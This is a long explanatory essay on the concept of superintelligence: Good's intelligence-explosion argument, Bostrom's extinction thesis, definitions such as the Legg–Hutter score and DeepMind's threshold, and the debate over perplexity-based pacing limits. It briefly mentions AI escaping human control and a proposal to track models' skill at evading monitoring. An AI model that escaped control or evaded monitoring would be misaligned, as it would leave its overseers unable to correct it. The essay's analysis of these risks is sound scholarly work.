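# Superintelligent AI: whether it is coherent, possible, likely or inevitable

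## The question and its background

Superintelligence, as most people in the field use the word, is AI that is far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it. Several of the largest technology companies have stated that they aim to, and well-informed people disagree about whether it can exist, how soon it might arrive and what it would do. In September 2026, employees of Anthropic, a leading AI company, said publicly that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people within the next few years. The next day, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) replied that nobody knows how to create a superintelligent machine or whether one is possible.

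Many people hold views between these two positions. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Dan Williams (2026) describes the predictions of many people in AI and AI safety. They expect that within a few years AI will do most of the work of building better AI, that systems far beyond the ablest humans will soon follow, and that the world will change radically very shortly after that. Williams leans towards doubt, but he points out that each prediction combines a claim about AI's direction with one about speed and scale. He thinks the best sceptical arguments count against the speed and scale but not the direction. They might show that progress will be slower, and superintelligence weaker and more uneven, than believers expect.

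So "sceptic" and "believer" are not very informative labels here. People who argue about superintelligence in public are usually arguing about at least five claims at once:

1. The idea is coherent: "far more intelligent than any human" picks out something definite.
2. Such a system is possible.
3. It is likely within some stated period.
4. Either extinction or utopia would follow from it.
5. It is coming whatever people choose to do.

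It is easy to accept one of these claims and reject the next. In 1961, the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem about the limits of formal systems that human minds are more sophisticated than any machine. He denied that a machine could equal or exceed a mind, but he could hardly have done so without attaching some sense to the idea.

In *The Singularity*, a philosophical analysis, David Chalmers (2010) defended an argument that superintelligence will come, probably within centuries. He also wrote that he would be surprised to see even human-level AI within three decades, and he put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half. On these estimates, whether superintelligence is likely depends on the period considered, so a claim that it is likely means little without a date.

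One can also think superintelligence likely and expect neither extinction nor utopia. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, sorted experts' public statements and found a large group who expect AI to take over much human work while civilisation carries on. This group is a slightly imperfect example, because its members mostly doubt that AI will gain radically new powers. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind provide a better one in *From AGI to ASI*. They take seriously the prospect that AI progress will keep accelerating past the human level, but insist that the result would not be omnipotent and that nobody can be certain it would cure ageing or restore the climate. Predictions of extinction or utopia are also about what would happen if superintelligence were built, so someone may be convinced both that it would kill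 everyone and that it is three hundred years away.

Finally, superintelligence is inevitable only if no choice anyone could realistically make would prevent it. This is a much stronger claim than that it is highly probable. A forecaster may think superintelligence likely precisely because rich companies are choosing to pursue it, and that forecast should change if the companies change their minds. Anyone who expects a catastrophe and campaigns to prevent it must also believe that choices still matter. Chalmers allowed for this by adding "absent defeaters" to his conclusion, where a defeater might be a nuclear war, a loss of interest, or a deliberate decision to prevent the research. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) made the stronger claim in *The Coming Technological Singularity*: "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", since any country that banned it would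 only let another get there first.

### Good's argument

Most of the expectations that Williams describes go back to a few sentences by the statistician Irving John Good, who had worked on German codes with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park during the Second World War. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that, since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

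Chalmers spells out a step that Good left to the reader. If people design a machine more intelligent than themselves, it will be better than they are at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than any that people could design. Because people designed this first machine, it can design one more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to each successor, and if every machine in the series uses this ability, intelligence keeps increasing.

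Even if each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one, it doesn't follow that intelligence rises very far. The sequence 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875, ... rises at every step but never reaches 2. An explosion requires the gains from one generation to the next to hold up or grow. Whether they would depends on how hard AI research becomes, which nobody can work out from the definition of an ultraintelligent machine. This is one reason Chalmers treats the move from slightly superhuman to vastly superhuman AI as a separate premise. He also says that the whole argument assumes there is such a thing as intelligence and that systems can be compared by how much of it they have.

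The reasoning also starts only once the first ultraintelligent machine has been built. Good had a theory of the brain and something close to a guess about how people would build one. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had joked that building a machine only as clever as a person would be a waste of effort, because people already have an easier way of producing human brains. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine at all, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one "at double the cost". He thought they would more likely than not do so in the twentieth century, and he expected the machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry. He was wrong about the century, but his guess about neural circuitry looks much better now that the leading AI companies build their systems from artificial neural networks.

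Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that man need ever make, on condition that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The film-maker and author James Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote Good usually leave out this condition, as Chalmers does. Barrat also found an autobiographical note from 1998 in which Good returned to the opening sentence of his paper, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good now suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", and he thought international competition would keep people from stopping the machines. He did not withdraw his prediction of an intelligence explosion in the note.

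### From the Singularity to company strategy

Vinge gave the idea its popular name, "the Singularity", by which he meant the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, a point past which existing models of the future stop working. He saw four routes to it: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He thought the event was unstoppable if it was possible, but he acknowledged that it might not be possible. Single neurons might do far more computing than most researchers believed, in which case the hardware of 1992 could be ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a brain, and the runaway growth in intelligence might never start.

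The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the word "Singularity" to a mass readership in 2005 and changed its meaning. In his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*, he uses it to mean the merging of people with AI through layers of virtual neurons connected to the brain. He expects this around 2045, and human-level AI by 2029. His evidence is mostly the price of computing. After inflation, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power when he wrote the sequel as it had in 2005, and he expects such gains to continue because each advance makes the next easier to design. His argument also needs a link from cheap computing to intelligence, and the philosopher Vincent Müller, in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), thinks treating intelligence as processing power is an obvious weakness.

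Predicted dates in this literature have a mixed record. The twentieth century ended without the machine Good had predicted. In 1996 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted a singularity by 2021, but he later disowned both the estimate and the reasoning behind it. The period Vinge gave has not yet ended. Missed dates are a good reason to distrust the next predicted date, but they don't tell us whether superintelligence is possible.

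Academics mostly ignored all this, as Chalmers complained in 2010. That changed in 2014 with *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom argued that an AI able to improve itself might rapidly surpass humanity and, if its makers managed it badly, cause human extinction. Raffi Khatchadourian, who profiled Bostrom for the New Yorker in *The Doomsday Invention* (2015), credited him with bringing the rigour of analytic philosophy to a messy set of ideas from the margins of academic life. The book became a best-seller, promoted by Elon Musk and recommended by Bill Gates. Many AI researchers thought it implausible or a distraction, and one compared the worry to overpopulation on Mars. AI at the time could barely guide a robot to open a door, which made Bostrom's case harder to accept, but the field advanced faster over the next decade than this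 suggested.

Sam Altman, who helped to found OpenAI at the end of 2015, admired the book. Earlier that year, in his blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he had described superhuman machine intelligence as "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". By 2023, he and two co-founders were planning for it in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. The Decoder, a technology news site, highlighted their claim that stopping superintelligence would be almost impossible, and that even something like a global surveillance regime might not succeed. One of those co-founders, Ilya Sutskever, later started Safe Superintelligence, a company whose only planned product is a safe superintelligence.

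Meta joined in 2025, when its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gathered the company's AI work into Meta Superintelligence Labs and told staff, in a memo obtained by Fortune (2025), that "developing superintelligence is coming into sight". A month later, in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* (2025), he promised superintelligence that "empowers everyone". Zuckerberg was describing a product for billions of users, while Altman had used the idea as a warning, so they probably did not have the same thing in mind.

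### What the companies are building

The systems behind this change of mood are neural networks, which are very large mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers called weights. Training a network means repeatedly giving it an example, measuring how far its output is from the desired one, and slightly adjusting the weights to reduce the error.

A language model is a neural network that engineers first train to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing and computer code. Predicting text well requires grammar, factual knowledge and something that at least resembles reasoning, so the network learns these as it improves. Engineers then train it further by rewarding answers that people prefer or that pass an automatic check, such as correct solutions to mathematics problems. Amadori and colleagues single out three turning points: GPT-3, which showed how much models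 gain from size; training on human feedback, which made ChatGPT possible; and "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, whereas a plain chatbot answers a question and stops. An agent might run a program, read the error message, change the code and try again, for minutes or for days. Much of what now worries or excites people about AI involves agents, because a system that acts can do more good and more damage than one that only answers questions.

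Researchers compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark score is evidence of how well a system does those tasks under those conditions, but it doesn't by itself show how well the system would do messier work. A fair amount of the disagreement about AI is about how much to infer from these scores.

Computing power, or "compute", is the amount of arithmetic a developer can run to train or use a model. Genewein and colleagues give a simple account of its growth. Better hardware multiplies the computing power that a dollar buys by about 1.5 each year. Spending on hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year over the last decade. More efficient algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to about a third each year, which has the same effect as tripling the hardware. Together these factors give 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, which Genewein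 and colleagues round down to tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute". Ten more years at that rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion. They warn that every factor is uncertain, and that it is harder still to say how much the extra computing would improve AI's abilities. The improvement could be large, or steady progress could require exponentially more computing.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means a system that performs about as well as a typical person on most cognitive tasks, though other writers set the bar higher or lower. Superintelligence is well beyond that level. The gap is easy to underestimate, because a machine could match an average person at nearly everything and still be worse than a good surgeon at planning an operation or a good lawyer at drafting a contract.

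By December 2026 the best systems could carry out large programming projects and find thousands of unknown security flaws in widely used software. They could also prove famous open problems in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis with a mathematician's help. Williams has doubts about superintelligence, but he thinks sceptics who want to be taken seriously have to start by acknowledging this progress.

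## What superintelligence is supposed to be

How close today's systems are to superintelligence depends on the definition, and definitions vary widely in how much they require. Most discussions start from Bostrom's 2014 book, where a superintelligence is an intellect whose cognitive performance is far above that of humans "in virtually all domains of interest". This definition concerns only performance, so it applies equally to a computer, an altered brain or a network of smaller minds, whether or not the system is conscious. It also compares the system with people one domain at a time, so it makes sense even if intelligence has more than one dimension.

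"Humans" is the least clear word in it. It could mean a typical person, the best specialist in each domain, or everyone working together. The Statement on Superintelligence, which a campaigning organisation called the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks" until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. This wording rules out the typical person as the standard, but it could mean outperforming each human individually or all humans working together. For example, a system could know more biology than any living biologist and still get much less done than the whole profession.

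Fletcher and Khan (2026) point out in *Pathways to AGI* that companies' definitions of AGI have the same gap. OpenAI's charter compares AI with humans at "most economically valuable work" and Google DeepMind's definition compares them at "most cognitive tasks", but neither specifies which humans. Fletcher and Khan regard these definitions as partly political, because a company's wording influences what outsiders measure and which awkward questions the company can put off.

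### The Legg–Hutter score

One way around the problem is to measure intelligence without mentioning humans. Legg and Hutter (2007) tried this in *Universal Intelligence*. They looked for what psychologists' definitions had in common, concluded that intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then expressed this definition mathematically.

In their framework an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number, and the agent answers with an action. Chess fits this pattern if winning brings a reward, and with some imagination so does almost any other task. The agent's score is

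Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E. The symbols mean the following:

- π (pi) is the agent, or more exactly its rule for choosing an action given everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is an environment, and E contains every environment that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
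- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short loop can print it. A trillion random coin flips have very high complexity.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the total. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the resulting score.

Suppose E contains only three environments. In the first, pressing "up" always earns a reward. In the second, the agent earns a reward whenever it does the opposite of what it did last time. The third is chess. Say their complexities are 2, 3 and 10 bits, though a real description of chess would be much longer. There are two agents, a simple learner that picks up easy patterns but cannot play chess, and a perfect chess engine that can do nothing else.

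| Environment | Weight | Learner's reward | Chess engine's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Up" pays | 1/4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Alternating pays | 1/8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Chess | 1/1,024 | 0 | 1 |
| **Score** | | **0.275** | **0.001** |

The learner easily scores higher. By Legg and Hutter's measure, IBM's chess supercomputer Deep Blue is likewise less intelligent than a program that only keeps a table of which actions have worked.

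They gave simple environments more weight for two reasons. Equal weights are mathematically impossible because there are infinitely many environments. They also wanted to reward the use of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 to come next, although a more complicated formula fits all four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Anyone who rejects that appeal still needs some other set of unequal weights, because equal weights would give no total.

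Legg and Hutter did not know how well a human would score. They thought a person might not score much higher than some machine-learning algorithms, because much of the brain specialises in information from the human senses. If so, a machine could far exceed the human score without being able to do anything worrying or impressive.

A common objection is that nobody can calculate the score. Proving that a program is the shortest one for something requires ruling out every shorter program, and there is no general way to tell whether a program that is still running will ever finish. Legg and Hutter replied that they were offering a definition, not a test. Mathematicians define randomness as the absence of any pattern, and that definition is still a good one even though no finite set of tests can confirm that a sequence has no pattern. A practical test could try an agent on a sample of environments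 and use a measure of complexity that also counts running time, which makes the measure computable. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) later developed an approximation, while acknowledging that the step from definition to test is not straightforward. Legg and Hutter's reply seems right to me as far as the concept goes, since many meaningful quantities can't be calculated exactly.

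 For a government that wants to know whether a particular system has crossed a line, it helps less.

The choice of programming language causes more trouble, because K(μ) depends on the language in which the programs are written, which the theory calls the "reference machine". In a language that had a one-bit command for chess but needed 5 and 6 bits for the two simple games, the learner's score would drop to 0.034, the chess engine's would rise to 0.5, and the ranking would reverse. Changing the language can alter any environment's complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two languages. But a difference of ten bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024.

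Legg and Hutter knew that scores depend on the choice of reference machine, but expected this to matter little for highly intelligent machines as long as the reference machine was simple. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that it can matter enormously. They imagine an environment in which the agent's first action leads either to full reward for ever ("heaven") or to none for ever ("hell"). They give this environment 99.9 per cent of the weight and share the rest among all the others. Any agent that happens to start with the right action then scores above 0.999, however stupid it is, and every other agent scores below 0.001. Rigging the weights this way takes only a fairly small change, since cutting every other environment's weight to a thousandth has the same effect as making its program about ten bits longer.

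Leike and Hutter also show that any agent a computer could run, even one that does nothing, scores as close as you like to the maximum on some reference machine. AIXI is a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and always picks the action with the highest expected reward. It gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine but scores near zero on some others. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

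A defender can reply that these reference machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter agree that the ones in their main proofs are unnatural. But nobody has satisfactorily explained what would make one natural. One attempt to find a natural machine failed because the mathematics had no solution. Requiring the machine to translate easily into some standard machine only moves the problem to choosing the standard. Genewein and colleagues, who include both Legg and Hutter, use the score to support the idea that general ability comes in degrees, rather than as a literal measure. They suggest restricting it to tasks of present and future human interest. This would deal with the rigged examples, but it would make the definition depend on human interests, when it was meant to be independent of humans.

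### DeepMind's threshold

Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and textbooks of 2010. It must do so on virtually any task that people care about, and in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. Ten thousand experts would put in 100,000 years of work over the decade, so the system would have to outdo at least that much within a year. This is a far higher bar than beating the best individual in each field. In this scheme, a system that only matched human experts at everything would fall between AGI and superintelligence.

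The comparison limits people to the technology of 2010 because people can do more as their tools improve, and AI is one of those tools. If people could use anything they can build, they could build a superintelligence and have it do the task, so no system could ever exceed them. The technology of 2010 was not good enough to build one.

Freezing the baseline makes the standard hard to test, though, because nobody can run the contest. The closest substitute is to look for problems that a whole field tried and failed to solve between 2010 and 2020. Genewein and colleagues' list of recent AI achievements includes a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can become infinite in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. Mathematicians did not prove this in the 2010s, but they were never a coordinated team of tens of thousands, so it is hard to say whether AI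 has met the standard even for this one problem.

A frozen baseline also becomes less relevant with time. A system might beat the experts of 2010, while people in 2035 could keep up with it fairly easily using ordinary AI tools. Judging whether humanity could still compete with a system, or control it, requires comparing it with people who have the tools available at the time.

Genewein and colleagues consider an alternative definition, "human obsolescence", that lets people use every tool, including the system itself. A system is superintelligent in this sense if it does virtually as well alone as it does with a large group of humans. They prefer the contest, partly because the obsolescence definition could be much harder to meet. They also think the name is misleading, since people would still have to use the system to get results they found worthwhile.

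### Six cases

The definitions classify some examples the same way and others differently. AlphaFold, in the table below, is DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins.

| Case | Bostrom | 2025 Statement | Legg–Hutter score | DeepMind's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | No | No | Very low | No |
| AlphaFold | No | No | Very low | No |
| Large corporation | Doubtful | No, as it is not AI | Unknown | No |
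| Human mind run 1,000 times faster | Yes | Arguable | Same as at normal speed | No |
| Superhuman at all but one task | Yes | Yes | Depends on the task | Yes |
| People who use AI | Baseline moves | Baseline moves | No human baseline | Baseline stays at 2010 |

A large corporation can design an airliner, which no individual can. But it is doubtful whether a corporation is an "intellect", and in many domains it does no better than its best employee. For example, no company writes better poems than the best poet. A corporation would hardly qualify under DeepMind's threshold, because a superintelligence has to outperform roughly a large corporation.

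The definitions differ most on the accelerated mind. Bostrom counts it as a superintelligence, specifically a "speed superintelligence". In a week it could study any subject for the equivalent of nineteen years, although there might be problems that this particular person would never solve. Its Legg–Hutter score would be the same as at normal speed, because the agent and the environment take turns and the time they take is not counted. Legg and Hutter accept this sort of consequence, saying that they do not care whether an agent is efficient, even if it looks up its answers in an impossibly large table. The accelerated mind would fall short of DeepMind's threshold, because it would do a thousand years of work in a year, about a hundredth of the minimum. A few hundred cooperating copies might pass, if the person was good enough at everything.

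Bostrom's "virtually all" allows for exceptions such as the system with one gap in its abilities. How much the gap matters depends on what it is. A system that could do everything except write limericks would be superintelligent by any sensible standard. One that was superhuman at everything except noticing its own mistakes probably could not exist, because that failure would spoil its work on most other tasks. There is also no agreed way to count tasks, and surgery might be one task or a thousand. People who want to deny that a system is superintelligent can therefore easily divide whatever it does badly into many tasks.

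### Vague or incoherent?

A vague term, such as "tall", has clear cases on both sides and unclear ones in between. An incoherent term, such as "the largest whole number", cannot apply to anything. The six cases suggest that "superintelligence" is vague. A chess engine clearly doesn't qualify, and a system that beat DeepMind's threshold by a wide margin clearly would. The version that lets people use any tool they can build is incoherent, but it is easy to avoid. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader argument that the concept is incoherent, based on how intelligence relates to power.

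Something can be regulated even if its definition is vague. Courts routinely apply terms like "reasonable care" and settle borderline cases as they arise. But a ban on superintelligence has to work before anyone has built one, so officials would need to judge in advance which projects were heading there. For that they would need something they could measure now, just as speed limits use a car's speed as a proxy for dangerous driving.

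Fletcher and Khan cite leaked documents in which Microsoft and OpenAI tied the arrival of AGI to OpenAI making $100 billion in profits. This threshold is more precise than anything in Bostrom, but it is a poor test of intelligence, because a popular chatbot could pass it and a brilliant system with no customers would fail. Fletcher and Khan add that such a contractual threshold may reward both companies for delay and for being unclear about what their systems can do.

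*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) defines intelligence in a way that people could test today. Two systems with the same background knowledge and computing budget each produce the same number of hypotheses in some field, and an agreed experiment checks them. The system whose hypotheses pass more often is more intelligent, with extra credit for ranking the good ones first. This only compares systems within a field, and it does not mark the point where superintelligence begins. Luuk thinks regulators should mostly limit what AI systems can do and what they have access to, which does not require a definition of superintelligence.

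Forecasters can also work without a precise definition, provided they state what they are forecasting, because two people who give dates twenty years apart may have different thresholds in mind. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into one capability score and extends the trend. The best models' scores rose by about 0.6 units a year on average, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Anyone can later check such a forecast, but someone still has to decide which score would amount to superintelligence, and that score may lie far beyond what existing tests can measure.

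### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI companies should use a different measure, how well their models predict text, to compare the models and inform shared safety standards (Pachocki, 2026). He also proposed that the companies agree on common limits, based partly on perplexity (a measure of text prediction), and cross none of them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a set milestone. He reasoned that most of modern AI's ability comes from training a predictor on a huge amount of data, so better prediction is the best single sign of progress.

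Suppose a model gave probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the next three fragments of a text. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of that is 1/4, which is the model's typical probability for the right answer. The model's perplexity is the inverse, 4, meaning that it was as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between four equally likely options. A better model that gave each fragment a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is about 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second.

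The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports the company's own figures for loss on internal code that it kept out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and models began to solve open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76, a fall in perplexity from 2.7 to 2.1. Nobody could have predicted from those two numbers what the later models would be able to do. There must also be a lowest possible perplexity, because some of any text is unpredictable however clever the reader is. Pachocki lists the fact that nobody knows this limit among the difficulties with the proposal. So perplexity can show that models are improving, but there is no value at which a model becomes superintelligent.

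The main reply came from Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but points out that it covers only the first stage of training and leaves out reinforcement learning, the later training by reward. By his figures, OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), relays that GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, a later reasoning model, but scores only 137 against o3's 149, so a limit based on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

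Kaplan also objects that developers could easily make the loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. If a model gives the letter Z a probability of zero, its perplexity is infinite on any test that contains a Z, although the model may be as capable as before. They expect auditors to catch tricks this crude but worry about subtler ones. Finally, Kaplan objects that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be the more dangerous route. He would also track the abilities of finished models, their skill at evading monitoring and how much they speed up AI research.

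Larsen and colleagues still support a limit on perplexity, because a partial limit is better than none and companies could add to it later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks perplexity is a good candidate for one measure among several. He quotes a commentator who prefers limiting perplexity to limiting computing power, since much recent progress seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, roughly estimates how much perplexity misses in models whose weights are public. Among reasoning models with the same perplexity after the first stage of training, capability still rose 52 per cent as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. Ivanov is unsure whether this carries over to the leading companies' private models, but if it does,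 a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress.

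## Whether intelligence is one thing that can be exceeded

A measure such as perplexity can rank models by intelligence only if intelligence can be measured on a single scale. Some critics think intelligence is a collection of many abilities, so no point on any scale corresponds to "smarter than humans."

The technology writer Kevin Kelly argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because intelligence is not a single dimension. Kelly thinks people picture intelligence as a ladder, with small animals near the bottom, geniuses near the top and AI about to climb past them. But nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, because they are good at different things. A squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is not very intelligent in most other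 ways. Calculators and search engines also exceed people at some tasks and not at others.

Kelly also argues from engineering that every design involves trade-offs, so a machine that does everything will do each thing worse than a machine built for it. Machines as a class can outrun and outlift people, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. He expects the same of AI: "no one entity will do all we do better."

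This prediction is hard to reconcile with the claim about meaning. Anyone who predicts that nothing will do everything better than people has to understand what it would be like if something did. If the prediction proved false, it would be reasonable to call the system that did so smarter than humans, however many dimensions intelligence has.

### Better at everything

The obvious reply to Kelly is that one system can be superior to another without a single scale of intelligence. One system dominates another if it is at least as good at every ability on a list and better at one or more of them. If a machine beats a person at mathematics, planning, persuasion and drawing, it is superior on that list regardless of how much weight each ability gets. Bostrom's domain-by-domain definition works roughly like this.

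Dominance also doesn't depend on how the tests are marked. Say a system scores 9 for mathematics and 4 for vision, while a person scores 5 and 6. The system leads by 13 to 11. If another examiner squares the vision marks, the ranking in vision stays the same, but the person now leads by 41 to 25. If the system had scored 7 for vision, it would have led in both subjects, and so would have had the higher total under any marking scheme that kept the order within each subject.

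Real measures have this weakness too. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that someone who scores six out of ten in a maths test is not 50 per cent better at maths than someone who scores four. A total of such marks depends partly on the examiners' arbitrary choices.

Kelly's objection fails against a system that is better than people at everything, but it has some force against one with mixed abilities. Whether such a system is smarter overall depends on how much weight each ability is given, and sensible people may choose different weights. Often the choice will hardly matter. If a system is far ahead of a person on ninety-nine abilities and slightly behind on one, only a very odd weighting favours the person. In closer cases, the most informative answer is a list of what the system can and cannot do. It matters who writes the list, though, because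 anyone can lengthen it with obscure abilities, such as recognising a relative by their cough.

### Whether people are general

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) gives a more careful version of the objection. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and until recently a leading AI researcher at Meta, is one of its four authors. The paper argues that evolution shaped human abilities for survival, so people find walking easy and chess hard, while the reverse is true for computers. Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest chess player of all time, but he is good at chess only compared with other people, since it is not particularly difficult to write a program that plays much better. On this view, humans think their intelligence is general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots.

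It is hard to dispute that people are poor at chess by any objective standard. If anything, this supports the case for superintelligence. If evolution had no more reason to make people good at molecular biology or tax law than at chess, human ability in those fields is easier for a machine to exceed than one might have thought.

LeCun had already said much of this on a podcast. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* describes the public argument that followed in December 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from. But he argued that brains are approximately Turing machines, which are idealised computers that can carry out any computation, and that such a system could learn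 anything computable with enough time, memory and data. He was also more impressed by chess than LeCun was, because humans evolved to hunt and gather and still invented chess, science and the 747.

Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have neither kind of intelligence. Universal intelligence would mean acting well in every computable environment, as the Legg–Hutter score requires, and nobody claims that humans can do this. Even if a brain is roughly a Turing machine, which they think is far from obvious, its memory, time and attention are finite, so it can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. Kelly had similarly objected that no real computer has infinite memory or time.

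They have a point about Turing machines. An old laptop would also qualify if someone kept adding memory to it, so this property can't be what makes people more intelligent than laptops. The tiny sliver is not a good measure either, because almost all possible problems interest no one. Hassabis's remark about inventing chess seems more relevant. People learn to do many things evolution did not prepare them for, and that is probably all most researchers mean by "general".

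### No Free Lunch

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that true generality is not feasible, citing the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. The theorem is, roughly, that no method of learning or searching beats any other on average over all possible problems.

Imagine three days, each either dry (0) or wet (1), which gives eight possible histories. A forecaster sees the first two days and predicts the third. One forecaster, the Repeater, always predicts that the third day will be like the second. Another, the Alternator, always predicts the opposite.

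| History | Repeater | Alternator |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | Right | Wrong |
| 001 | Wrong | Right |
| 010 | Wrong | Right |
| 011 | Right | Wrong |
| 100 | Right | Wrong |
| 101 | Wrong | Right |
| 110 | Wrong | Right |
| 111 | Right | Wrong |

Each forecaster is right four times out of eight, and no other rule would do better. Whatever the weather on the first two days, the third is wet in one history and dry in another, so any prediction is right in one and wrong in the other. A superintelligence would score 50 per cent, the same as a meteorologist or a tossed coin. Searching works the same way. If there may be a prize behind door A, door B, both or neither, someone who opens A first finds a prize at once in two of the four cases, and so does someone who opens B first.

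This result depends on counting all eight histories equally, but in real weather they are not equally likely. Suppose each day has a 90 per cent chance of being like the day before. The histories 000 and 111 then have a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.405 each, while 011 and 100 have 0.045 each. The Repeater is right in exactly these four histories, so it is now right 90 per cent of the time, and the Alternator 10 per cent.

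Counting every problem equally amounts to assuming a world with almost no patterns in it. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of 0s and 1s of any given length have a description more than ten bits shorter than the string itself, so nearly all of them look like the results of coin flips. In a world made of such strings, experience wouldn't help predict anything, and a brain would use energy for no benefit. Very little therefore follows from the theorem about whether a machine could outperform people in the real world. It also gives no reason to prefer specialists to generalists without some assumption about which problems they will face. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that performance depends on assumptions of this kind.

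The theorem rules out a machine that is better than every alternative at every problem, but hardly anyone proposes one. Even the Legg–Hutter score gives simple environments more weight, so it does not use the theorem's average, and some agents score higher than others. Genewein and colleagues point out that a specialised algorithm may outscore AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest Legg–Hutter score, on a particular set of tests, but that AIXI eventually scores higher as the set grows broader, provided that both have the same training data.

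### Finite resources

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue for specialization without relying on the theorem. A developer has finite energy and computing power, and dividing them among infinitely many tasks leaves nothing for each. Even with only a few tasks, a system that concentrates on one should do better at it than a system that attempts them all, and training a network on conflicting tasks can make it worse at them. They cite AlphaFold's success with proteins and conclude that separate AIs should handle protein folding and household tasks such as laundry.

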